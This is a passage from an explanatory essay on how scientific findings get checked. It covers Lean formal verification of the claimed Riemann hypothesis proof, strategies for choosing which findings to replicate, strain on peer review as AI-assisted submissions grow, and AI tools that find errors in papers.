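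DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, saw this release as confirmation of their argument. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release industrial pollution of mathematics. One of their objections, that somebody must still check the definitions, is right. Their example is Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. It holds for a cube but fails for a picture frame, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids it covers. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will "always" report failure for truly interesting theorems. That was already wrong, because Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026.

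DeMillo and Lipton's other technical objection is that the checker itself may have bugs. This became a serious concern in the summer of 2026. They report that Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and that a separate checker, nanoda, also missed the error. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, confirms in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models found a cluster of bugs in Lean and other proof assistants, but he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit one without being explicitly asked to.

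Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, of which there are now 36. A bug in one is less likely to be in all the others, although the Collatz case shows it can happen. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

### What formal checking has found

Formal checking sometimes reveals serious mistakes, but several major theorems have passed with little trouble. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked others to formalise one of his own proofs because he had "small lingering doubts" about it (quoted in a presentation on Lean, 2026). Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, although they didn't fully understand it.

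In 2024 mathematicians working towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem found a mistake in a 1960s argument about an algebraic tool called divided powers. A widely used theory in geometry depended on that argument. Experts had little doubt that the result was true, and they soon found a different proof in the appendix of an old textbook. Like Kempe's mistake, this one had caused no contradictions.

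In 2026, the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields and found that its main theorem, about when the theory is stable, was false. The paper had been cited for twenty years without the error coming to light. It was one of the first physics papers that anyone had tried to formalise, so errors like this may be common in theoretical physics, though one case isn't enough to estimate how common.

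AI systems can also find mistakes in papers written in ordinary language. Google researchers reported in early 2026 that the company's Gemini model had found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major result. The paper's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction achieved it only approximately. The preprint's authors confirmed the problem.

None of these cases gives an error rate, because people choose which proofs to check. They tend to pick famous theorems, which have already had many careful readers, or proofs they have reason to doubt.

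Formal checking may soon cover more ordinary papers because it now takes much less work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in eleven days. Anthropic says the result is 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him time on a much larger machine.

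Mathematicians are also checking their own work this way. Taylor (2026) describes formalising two joint papers in Lean within a month in early 2026, in *Lean for the working mathematician*. By November, more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community had done the same. Taylor had little programming experience and estimates that ten hours of classes were enough to learn to tell whether a paper had been formalised correctly. AI writes the Lean proof, so the author mostly needs to understand the definitions and statements.

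Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together. Checking each part as it is written catches mistakes that would otherwise surface only when the rest is done, or after publication.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. Reading all 17 million lines at one line a second, without breaks, would take a person more than six months.

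The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked each of the points on which a formal proof can mislead:

| What had to be true | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
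| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that exact statement | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability |

They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

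Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The next day it passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

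This reversed the order that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they had discussed the proof in seminars, restated it or used it in other work. A week before the proof appeared, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that belief in a Lean-verified result is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but mathematicians also take most published theorems on authority. And anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the Lean checks, while Voevodsky's readers would have needed the expertise and patience to work through his lemma.

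Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has been using AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still takes its central inequality from the Lean code. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof nobody can read is almost useless, even if it is correct, because students and researchers can't learn new techniques from it. This is a reasonable complaint about an unexplained proof, but the theorem is no less certain. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. Unreadable proofs may also not stay unreadable for long. Along with the 76,000-line version, Sernau and colleagues released a 300,000-line edition intended for human readers.

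## Whether every finding needs to be checked

Replicating every published finding would probably be wasteful, because most findings have little influence. It usually makes sense to check the important ones first. But that doesn't justify the replication rates measured in psychology, which are far lower than those assumed in the best-known argument for selective replication. And if researchers check only the findings that interest them, nobody learns how many of the others are wrong.

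### The argument for checking only some findings

Most findings influence very little later work. In the psychology data that Lewandowsky and Oberauer used for *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of articles had five or fewer citations three years after publication, and only 1.3% had more than 50. An error in a finding that nobody uses does little harm. According to Ankel-Peters and colleagues, the economist Daniel Hamermesh argues that only influential studies need replication.

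Checking also takes time and money that could go to new research. *What to Replicate?* (Isager, 2018) describes a researcher who can afford either to replicate an old study or to run a new one. Isager, Coles, Lakens and colleagues had argued in a commentary that year that the right choice depends on the costs and benefits. In *The Costs and Benefits of Replications*, Lakens (2018) complains that psychologists call replications "too costly" without saying what they would be willing to pay. Even very expensive research can be replicated. Nobody is likely to build a second Large Hadron Collider, but the first has two detectors so that independent teams can replicate each other's work.

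Suppose a laboratory plans a $100,000 project that will be worthless if an earlier finding is false, and a $10,000 replication would reliably show whether that finding is true. Replicating first saves money on average if the finding has more than a 10% chance of being false. If ten laboratories plan such projects and would all hear about the result, the threshold falls to 1%.

The argument's last premise is that scientists' interest in a finding shows whether it is worth testing. If so, researchers don't have to predict which findings will matter. They can publish first, see which findings interest other scientists, and replicate those.

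### A simulation of selective replication

Lewandowsky and Oberauer compared two systems in a simulated community of honest psychologists. In each run, the psychologists do 100 experiments, and about 9% of the effects they look for are real. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive.

In one system, researchers repeat every significant result and publish only those that replicate. In the other, they publish every significant result immediately, and the community replicates only those it finds interesting. Each finding gets a random citation count, drawn from the distribution for real psychology papers, and usually counts as interesting if its citation count is in the top 10%. True and false findings are equally likely to count as interesting.

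Both systems confirmed about the same number of true, interesting effects, but replicating before publication took around ten more experiments per run, or about 10% more work. The simulation's settings imply these averages if exactly a tenth of findings are interesting:

| Per 100 initial experiments | Replicate before publication | Replicate only what attracts interest |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results | 11.75 | 11.75 |
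| Replications | 11.75 | 1.2 |
| True, interesting effects confirmed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Published findings that nobody has replicated | 0 | 10.6 |
| False findings among these | 0 | 4.1 |

To arrive at a confirmed, interesting finding, both systems have to check whether it interests scientists and whether it replicates. Checking for interest takes less effort than running an experiment, so doing it first saves work. Lewandowsky's summary, *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, calls this result an inevitable consequence of assuming that some findings interest scientists more than others.

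The saving was larger in other versions of the simulation. When a good theory guided the experiments, more of them succeeded, so replicating everything first took nearly 40% more work. It took at least 50% more when researchers also replicated convincing null results. The saving remained when questionable methods raised the false positive rate to 20%.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. On these settings, 39% of the unreplicated findings are false, and the simulation doesn't count any harm they do. Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) finds it surprising that social psychology could be robust if only a quarter of its findings replicate. The simulation shows that the replicated findings in such a literature are reliable, but not that the literature as a whole is.

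Lewandowsky and Oberauer propose that journals publish unreplicated findings provisionally, with a ban on citations and media coverage for perhaps a year, and publicly withdraw any that then fail to replicate. Journals don't generally do this, so readers can easily mistake an unreplicated finding for an established one.

The simulation also assumes far more replication than psychologists do. The simulated scientists replicate about a tenth of their positive findings, or more if the threshold for interest is less strict. In psychology, only about 0.3% of papers ever receive a direct replication, by the rough estimate given earlier. Someone persuaded by the simulation should want many more replications of prominent findings.

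### Choosing by value and uncertainty

Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose a general rule for choosing among possible replications:

replication value = value of knowing whether the claim is true × uncertainty about it

Uncertainty is highest when a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The rule gives a low score to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word spells a different colour. The effect is important, but psychology classes replicate it every year, so there is little uncertainty about it. Cost also matters, since two cheap replications can be worth more than one expensive one.

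Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, turn the rule into a formula that needs only three numbers:

replication value = citations ÷ (age in years + 1) × 1 ÷ √(sample size)

Citations are a proxy for value, and sample size is a proxy for uncertainty because small studies give less precise estimates. In a reply to critics, Isager and colleagues discuss two psychology papers from 2015 that show how much the choice of measure matters. The scores below assume that citations were counted nine years after publication.

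| | Olson and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 303 | 123 |
| Sample size | 33 | 213 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Replication value | 303 ÷ 10 ÷ √33 = 5.3 | 123 ÷ 10 ÷ √213 = 0.8 |

The formula gives the Olson study a score about six times as high as the Dai study's. But the Olson study has strong evidence that its effect exists, and only the size is uncertain, whereas the Dai result barely reached significance. A rival method that ranks studies by how ambiguous their statistical evidence is would put the Dai study first.

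For someone trying to expose false findings, the Dai study is probably the better one to check. The Olson paper has about 2.5 times as many citations, so it should come first only if the Dai finding is less than 2.5 times as likely to be false. The p-values differ so much that the ratio is probably higher. Isager and colleagues recommend using the formula only to make a shortlist, which researchers would then examine in detail.

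Researchers already choose what to replicate roughly by importance and uncertainty. Isager and colleagues found that replicated psychology studies had a median of 9.25 citations a year and 57 participants, compared with 2.67 citations and 113 participants for studies taken from meta-analyses. The citations were counted after the replications, which may have affected the counts. But Isager and colleagues also examined 68 replication reports that explained the choice of study, and 52 mentioned its importance and 51 mentioned uncertainty about it.

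The replication value rule can't be used to decide how many findings to check, because it compares replications only with each other and not with new studies. Feldman (2025) argues in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability* that replications are so rare that almost any first replication is worthwhile, and that a finding good enough to publish is good enough to replicate. Feldman's team has completed over 120 replications, some of which uncovered errors that led to formal expressions of concern about the original papers. Feldman also reports that reviewers have used replication value to judge the team's submissions, although the rule was meant to help researchers choose a study to replicate, not to help journals reject finished work.

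### When interesting findings are more likely to be wrong

Surprising results attract attention, and they are also more likely to be false because they seemed unlikely beforehand. Lewandowsky and Oberauer make this point about research aimed at eye-catching effects, but they assume in their simulation that a finding's truth is unrelated to how interesting it is. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether widely cited findings replicate less often.

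If false findings were twice as likely as true ones to attract interest, 56% of the interesting findings in the simulation would be false before anyone replicated them, instead of 39%. Replicating these findings would then be more likely to expose an error, so the case for choosing them would still hold, and there would be reason to check them sooner.

The main danger is that a finding is checked too late or never. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* argues that replications are most useful soon after publication, when they can still reduce a false finding's influence. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* describes a landmark social science study that its journal retracted because of a coding error. By then, the lead investigator had received millions of dollars in funding based largely on the mistaken results.

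Ioannidis (2012) argues that science doesn't correct itself by default. Without replication, researchers can't tell the true discoveries in the literature from the false ones. Even famous findings can go unreplicated. Feldman says the team has replicated findings from as far back as the 1970s that had thousands of citations but no published independent direct replication.

Citations also depend on a scientist's status. A famous scientist's minor result may get more citations than an unknown scientist's important one, so researchers who use citations to decide what to replicate will sometimes choose the less important finding.

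### Influence that citations don't show

A finding can matter even if few researchers would want to replicate it. Isager and colleagues used comparison studies that had all been included in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Half of these comparison studies were cited fewer than three times a year. Few were likely to interest researchers looking for a study to replicate, but each had contributed to a conclusion that doctors, teachers or other researchers might use.

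One false study usually has little effect on the result of a large meta-analysis, but a bias shared by many of the studies can have a large one. Suppose a treatment doesn't work, and journals publish only the 20 small studies that found a benefit by chance. A meta-analysis of those studies will show a clear benefit, even though none of them seemed important enough to replicate.

Citation counts also miss much of a finding's effect on policy, medicine and the courts. Bekkers (2025), in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, would choose which findings to replicate partly by their effect on society instead of by citations and sample size. Isager and colleagues agree that citations are a crude measure, and welcome a proposal to also count references in legal documents. These changes would improve the choice of findings to replicate, but wouldn't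 help with those whose influence nobody has traced.

### Whether rare checks deter anyone

In the simulation, researchers behave the same way whether or not anyone will check their work. Real researchers might be more careful if they expected a check, so a replication could improve many papers besides the one it tests.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues base their main argument for policing replications, which openly challenge a named paper, on the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of organised scepticism. This norm calls on scientists to scrutinise each other's claims. Merton thought scientists were subject to "rigorous policing" by their colleagues, perhaps more than people in any other field. Ankel-Peters and colleagues find little sign of such policing in economics, and argue that making data public will create strong incentives for honest work only if people test the data.

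Ankel-Peters and colleagues want replicators to name their target because readers otherwise have to work out whether a new result contradicts an old one. A replicator who openly challenges a finding also has to show that the original result should have appeared again. They compare replicators to police, who gather evidence but leave the verdict to others.

Current rates probably deter very few people. Suppose a researcher considers reporting only the most flattering of several analyses. The threat of exposure outweighs the benefit only if:

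chance of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from the flattering result

In leading economics journals, 1.4 to 2.6% of papers are checked. Even if every check exposed the problem, the penalty would have to be about 40 to 70 times the researcher's gain to deter carelessness or misconduct. The penalty is often small, because authors lose few citations after a failed replication. Deterrence also can't prevent false findings that arise by chance in honest work.

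Using more replications to police research could have drawbacks. Economists often see such replications as hostile, which makes them risky for young researchers, and Hamermesh suspects that editors avoid them because they attract fewer citations than original work. Weinerova and colleagues want replications to be common, but as constructive feedback rather than a "police" force. Routine replications might deter carelessness just as well, since authors would still expect someone to check their work.

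### Random audits and targeted checks

A random audit, in which every paper has the same chance of being checked, would extend deterrence to researchers who publish obscure papers. It would also measure how often findings are wrong, which targeted checks can't do. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that choosing studies by replication value prevents an accurate estimate of a field's replication rate.

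Suppose a field has 10,000 findings, of which 1,000 are influential. Half of the influential findings and 40% of the others are false, so 41% of all the findings are false. Researchers have the resources for 100 replications, and each one gives the right answer.

| How they choose the 100 | Influential errors found, on average | All errors found, on average | What they learn about the overall error rate |
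|---|---|---|---|
| All from the influential findings | 50 | 50 | Little; the sample suggests 50% |
| At random from all findings | 5 | 41 | The rate to within about 10 percentage points |
| 50 at random from each group | 25 | 45 | The rate to within about 12 points, after weighting |

Targeted checks find ten times as many errors in influential findings as random checks do, but replicating all 1,000 influential findings wouldn't reveal the error rate of the other 9,000. Splitting the checks between the two methods is a good compromise. It catches half as many errors in influential findings as full targeting does, and if researchers weight each group by its size, it estimates the overall error rate almost as precisely as a fully random audit.

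The bias can be worse when replicators choose findings they already doubt, so Kühberger and Schulte-Mecklenbeck (2018), in *Selecting target papers for replication*, favour random selection. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study* bases the choice on the project's goal, because assessing a whole field requires a different sample from testing a particular claim. Random selection also works only if researchers can test the findings they draw, and SCORE's teams managed to do so for only about one in nine eligible papers.

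### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has measured well:

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Are popular findings more likely to be false? | Replications of randomly chosen findings with both high and low citation counts |
| Do neglected findings affect important conclusions? | A random sample of meta-analyses and policy documents, traced back to the findings they rely on, with replications of those findings |
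| Does the threat of a check make researchers more careful? | A trial in which some journals, chosen at random, announce audits in advance, followed by equally thorough checks of papers from all the journals |
| Would the money do more good in new research? | Matched grants for replications and new studies, with a count of the later projects that each one helped or saved |

Whether every finding needs to be checked is only partly an empirical question, because people can agree on what a study achieved and still disagree about its worth. Data alone also can't determine how many false findings a field should tolerate. Rubin argues in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* that the best replication rate is unknown and depends on the purpose of the research. Exploratory work should produce more false leads than research that doctors are about to apply, and a field could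 reach a replication rate of nearly 100% by studying only what it already understood.

Rubin thinks part of the problem is overconfidence. In six forecasting studies, people expected an average of about 63% of findings to replicate, but only about 50% did. More realistic expectations would make unreplicated findings less dangerous, which Lewandowsky and Oberauer's proposal requires. But a doctor who knows that half of all findings fail to replicate still can't tell whether a particular treatment works without evidence about that treatment.

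## Scrutiny per paper as research output grows

The number of papers that scientists write seems to be growing faster than the time they spend reviewing them. Language models have widened the gap since 2024. After publication, readers in large fields concentrate on papers that are already well known, so more papers may get no careful reader even if the average paper gets as much attention as before.

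### Measuring scrutiny per paper

Scrutiny per paper is the expert time available for checking, divided by the number of papers published:

scrutiny per paper = researchers × checking hours per researcher ÷ papers

Some of these hours go to peer review before publication. After publication, scientists check a paper by reading it closely enough to notice a mistake or by repeating the work. Few people can repeat work that requires rare equipment or skills.

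Only the reviewing hours have a published estimate. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) cites more than 100 million hours for 2020. Established journals published roughly 2.5 million articles that year, which works out at about 40 hours of reviewing per published article, though much of that time went to manuscripts that the journals rejected.

The example below starts from that figure and follows an invented field for ten years. The number of papers grows by 6% a year and the number of researchers by 3%. Each researcher spends 20 hours reviewing, 50 hours reading closely and 10 hours repeating other people's work each year. All of these inputs are assumptions.

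| | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100,000 | 134,000 |
| Papers per year | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Reviewing, hours per paper | 40 | 30 |
| Close reading, hours per paper | 100 | 75 |
| Repeating the work, hours per paper | 20 | 15 |

Scrutiny per paper falls by a quarter, even though each researcher spends as much time reviewing as before. If researchers also cut their reviewing time by a third, reviewing drops from the original 40 hours per paper to 20.

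### Whether papers are outgrowing scientists

Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, counted articles in journals that both Scopus and the Web of Science cover. The total rose from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, an increase of 47%, or about 6.6% a year, although the paper gives the yearly rate as 5.6%. Five publishers accounted for over 70% of the increase. The largest contributor, MDPI, took an average of 37 days from submission to acceptance in 2022, while most of the other publishers compared took more than 130.

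Hanson and colleagues say the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all, over the same period, but their evidence for this is weaker. They mainly used the number of new PhDs in 37 mostly rich countries, with data up to 2020. They also used UNESCO figures on researchers per million people, which they extrapolated linearly to 2022.

Older studies found that the number of scientists kept pace with the number of papers. According to *Please, no more scientific journals!* (2019), the number of authors rose by about 75% in a decade, from 3.1 to 5.3 million, while the number of papers rose by 50%. *The Memory of Science* (2016) estimates that the number of researchers grew by 4 to 6% a year between 1997 and 2012, at least as fast as the number of papers. Papers may have started to grow faster than researchers only in the past decade, which these studies don't cover. Author counts also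 rise when teams get larger, because each paper lists more people.

*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields. Recent cohorts had their names on more papers than earlier ones, but when Leibel accounted for larger teams by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was flat or falling. Most of these researchers had started publishing by 2015, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of language models.

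Journals that handle manuscripts through ScholarOne, a widely used system, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to Hansen (2026) in *The Pressure Point*. In the first quarter of 2026 they received 33% more than a year earlier. The number of scientists can't have grown nearly that much in a year.

The number of published papers is growing more slowly than the number of submissions, because editors are rejecting more manuscripts. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that editorial decisions rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections (rejections without peer review) rose by 72%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

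A rejected manuscript can still go to a less selective journal. Dahl found that submissions in early 2026 were up 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the same quarter of 2025, compared with 20% at journals that had received more than 1,500. Some of this gap arises because journals picked for having had a quiet quarter will tend to have a busier one later. But Dahl notes that small journals often depend on part-time editors and volunteers, so they would struggle to screen a large number of weak papers. The data can't show how the growth divides between weak papers and legitimate research.

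### The supply of reviewers

The share of peer-review invitations that scientists accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarises eight years of ScholarOne data. The pool of potential reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018, while the number of invitations has more than doubled.

If invitations doubled and the acceptance rate halved, reviewers agreed to about as many reviews as before. The pool was 54% larger, so the number of reviews per person fell by about a third. This estimate is approximate because the figures cover slightly different years.

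Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they get. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair (2026), the company that owns ScholarOne.

Some editors have stopped looking for reviewers. In December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner described getting a rejection letter from a journal that had not reviewed the paper. The journal wrote that submissions had risen dramatically and that reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace". In the post, *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) also mentions having reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

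Turner probably belongs to a small minority who do most of the reviewing. Moreno cites a study of biomedical research in which 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. The same study found that, under several assumptions, there were enough potential reviewers to meet demand. The shortage is therefore partly due to reviews being shared unevenly, and better matching or stronger incentives could relieve it without more scientists.

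The AI conference AAAI expanded its programme committee faster than its submissions grew. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled the committee to 28,000 people. That raised the number of committee members per submission from about 0.6 to almost one. But at least two thirds of the members weren't on the committee the year before. Verma says early-career researchers do much of the world's peer reviewing, and some of the new members may have had little experience of judging papers.

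It is harder to tell whether the reviews themselves have become worse. Moreno warns that overloaded reviewers may comment on a paper's presentation and miss a weak assumption, and that editors notice delays more easily than shallower reviews. Journal editors at a meeting described by Neyazi also suspected that reviewers with more requests and less time were writing worse reviews. Neither Moreno nor Neyazi measured this. Silverchair concludes that peer review is under growing strain but still mostly works. Hours spent reviewing are also becoming a poorer measure of scrutiny, since 53% of the reviewers in Silverchair's survey said they use AI for some of the work.

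### What language models changed

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of language models and scientific output. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted on three sites between January 2018 and June 2024. Preprints are papers that scientists post online before or instead of publishing them in a journal.

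To detect AI use, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its wording differed from the originals. They then flagged later abstracts with the same differences and counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged paper onwards. The researchers compared how many papers these authors posted before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

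| Site | Main subjects | Increase in papers after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | social sciences, law | 59.8% |

The increase was as high as 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This makes sense if the main benefit was help with writing in English.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't prove that the models caused the increase. An author who happens to be finishing several papers at once has more reason to use a model and more papers that the method could flag.

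Language models also seem to have made it harder to tell which papers deserve attention. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers with no sign of AI use, but with a lower chance among papers flagged for it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who uses polished prose as a quick sign of careful work will now often choose badly.

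Many of the extra papers are in areas where readers already have too much to read. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 1.1 million papers and found more signs of AI text in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who often post preprints.

These studies end in 2024, and the models have improved a lot since then. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's submissions for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. At the 2016–2024 growth rate, September 2026 would have had about 24,700. Even if AI had also raised every author's output by 36%, the total would have been only about 33,700. Either newer models have a larger effect or they have brought in people who wouldn't otherwise have submitted. Boboris says that submissions per author have risen sharply,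 which supports the first explanation. Submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, a November 2026 study of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, finds that the overall effect of language models on research is still limited. But this finding is based mainly on the papers' language, such as the variety of words and the density of technical terms. These measures can stay the same while the number of papers doubles, and the study's data end before the surge of 2026.

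AI systems can also add papers without adding anyone able to check them. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, all of which needed existing mathematicians to read them.

### Limits on submissions

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month in all subjects. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, though less thoroughly than peer reviewers would. The papers submitted in September led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. A rejected paper still counts towards the limit because it has taken up a moderator's time.

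arXiv's submission limit hasn't yet reduced the total number of submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get round it by taking turns to submit. It also doesn't affect people who used to post one paper a year and now post six.

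Others want to change how much review each paper gets. Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (December 2026) announced a plan for coping with more submissions and fewer willing reviewers. A commenter on Dahl's post suggested light checks for most papers and full peer review only when it is particularly important to know whether a paper is trustworthy. This would focus experts' time on the papers where errors do the most harm, but someone would have to identify those papers before experts had read them.

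### How readers spread their attention

As a field grows, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already famous. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the distribution changed like this as the field grew:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
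|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they crowd each other out before any can spread through the field.

Attention to most papers also fades quickly. In fields that publish about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers get about as many citations each year as the year before. Yearly citations fall by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1%, and by up to a quarter for those outside the top 5%. A paper whose citations fall by a quarter each year gets about three quarters of its total citations in the first five years of the decline. An error that goes unnoticed in those years is much less likely to be found later.

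Because of this concentration, an average can be misleading. Suppose papers in a field get two careful readers on average, however large the field becomes, and those readers are distributed as citations are in electrical engineering. Papers in the bottom half then average 1.75 careful readers each when the field publishes 10,000 papers a year, but about 0.8 when it publishes 100,000. If these readers choose at random among the papers in the bottom half, the share of those papers with no careful reader rises from 17% to about 45%, even though the average for the whole field is still two.

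Citations are only a rough guide to reading, so the true figures could be quite different. Chu and Evans also can't rule out other causes of the concentration in citations. They did find that a field's size had an effect beyond that of time, which suggests that the obvious alternative, that fields become more settled with age, isn't the full explanation. Even veteran scientists cited the famous papers more as their field grew.

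Concentration does at least give the most readers to the papers that most people rely on, though neglected papers can still feed into meta-analyses.

### Whether other kinds of checking make up the difference

The growing number of researchers points towards more checking, as do larger teams, in which more people can catch a mistake before submission. But co-authors share the same data and the same interest in publishing, so they are a poor substitute for independent readers. *The Memory of Science* also notes that doctoral training has become more specialised. A field can therefore gain thousands of scientists while the number who could judge a particular paper hardly changes.

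Better search tools may help readers find neglected papers. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 246 million visits to arXiv papers around the time that Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people who came from Google, Bing users began to open newer and less-cited papers. Researchers who adopted language models also cited papers that had about 2% fewer citations on average. The effect is tiny compared with the concentration that Chu and Evans found, and it may not last, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested favoured highly cited papers. Readers who find a neglected paper also may not check its findings.

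The falling share of papers that nobody cites is even weaker evidence of more checking, since it largely reflects longer reference lists.

Public comments are better evidence, because a critical comment usually means somebody has examined the paper. The website PubPeer lets anyone discuss a published paper, anonymously if they prefer. Its users have exposed many duplicated images and impossible statistics, and some of their comments have led to retractions. Preprint sites such as bioRxiv also allow comments, so readers can point out a problem before a journal accepts the paper.

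These sites add a kind of scrutiny that hardly existed 20 years ago, but most papers never receive a comment. Commenters tend to work from what they can see in the paper, so they can often spot a copied image but usually miss a result that was due to chance. A paper with no comments may have had many careful readers who found nothing wrong, or it may have had none.

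## What AI systems can check in published papers

AI systems can now look for mistakes in nearly any paper and rerun most published analyses if the authors have shared their data and code. In principle, almost every new paper could get some kind of check. The share of findings that are replicated would rise much less, because a replication needs new data, which somebody usually has to collect. Automated checks also raise false alarms, which experts then have to sort out.

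### Numbers that don't add up

The simplest check is whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other, which requires only the paper itself. If 20 people each rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average can't be 3.48, because whole numbers can't add up to 69.6. A program can also recompute a p-value from the statistics printed beside it.

Language models have made such checks more flexible because they can find the relevant numbers in ordinary text and write code to compare them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, then gave the copies to 12 AI reviewers. The best systems caught 91% of the numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% by reading alone and 91%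 when it could write and run code.

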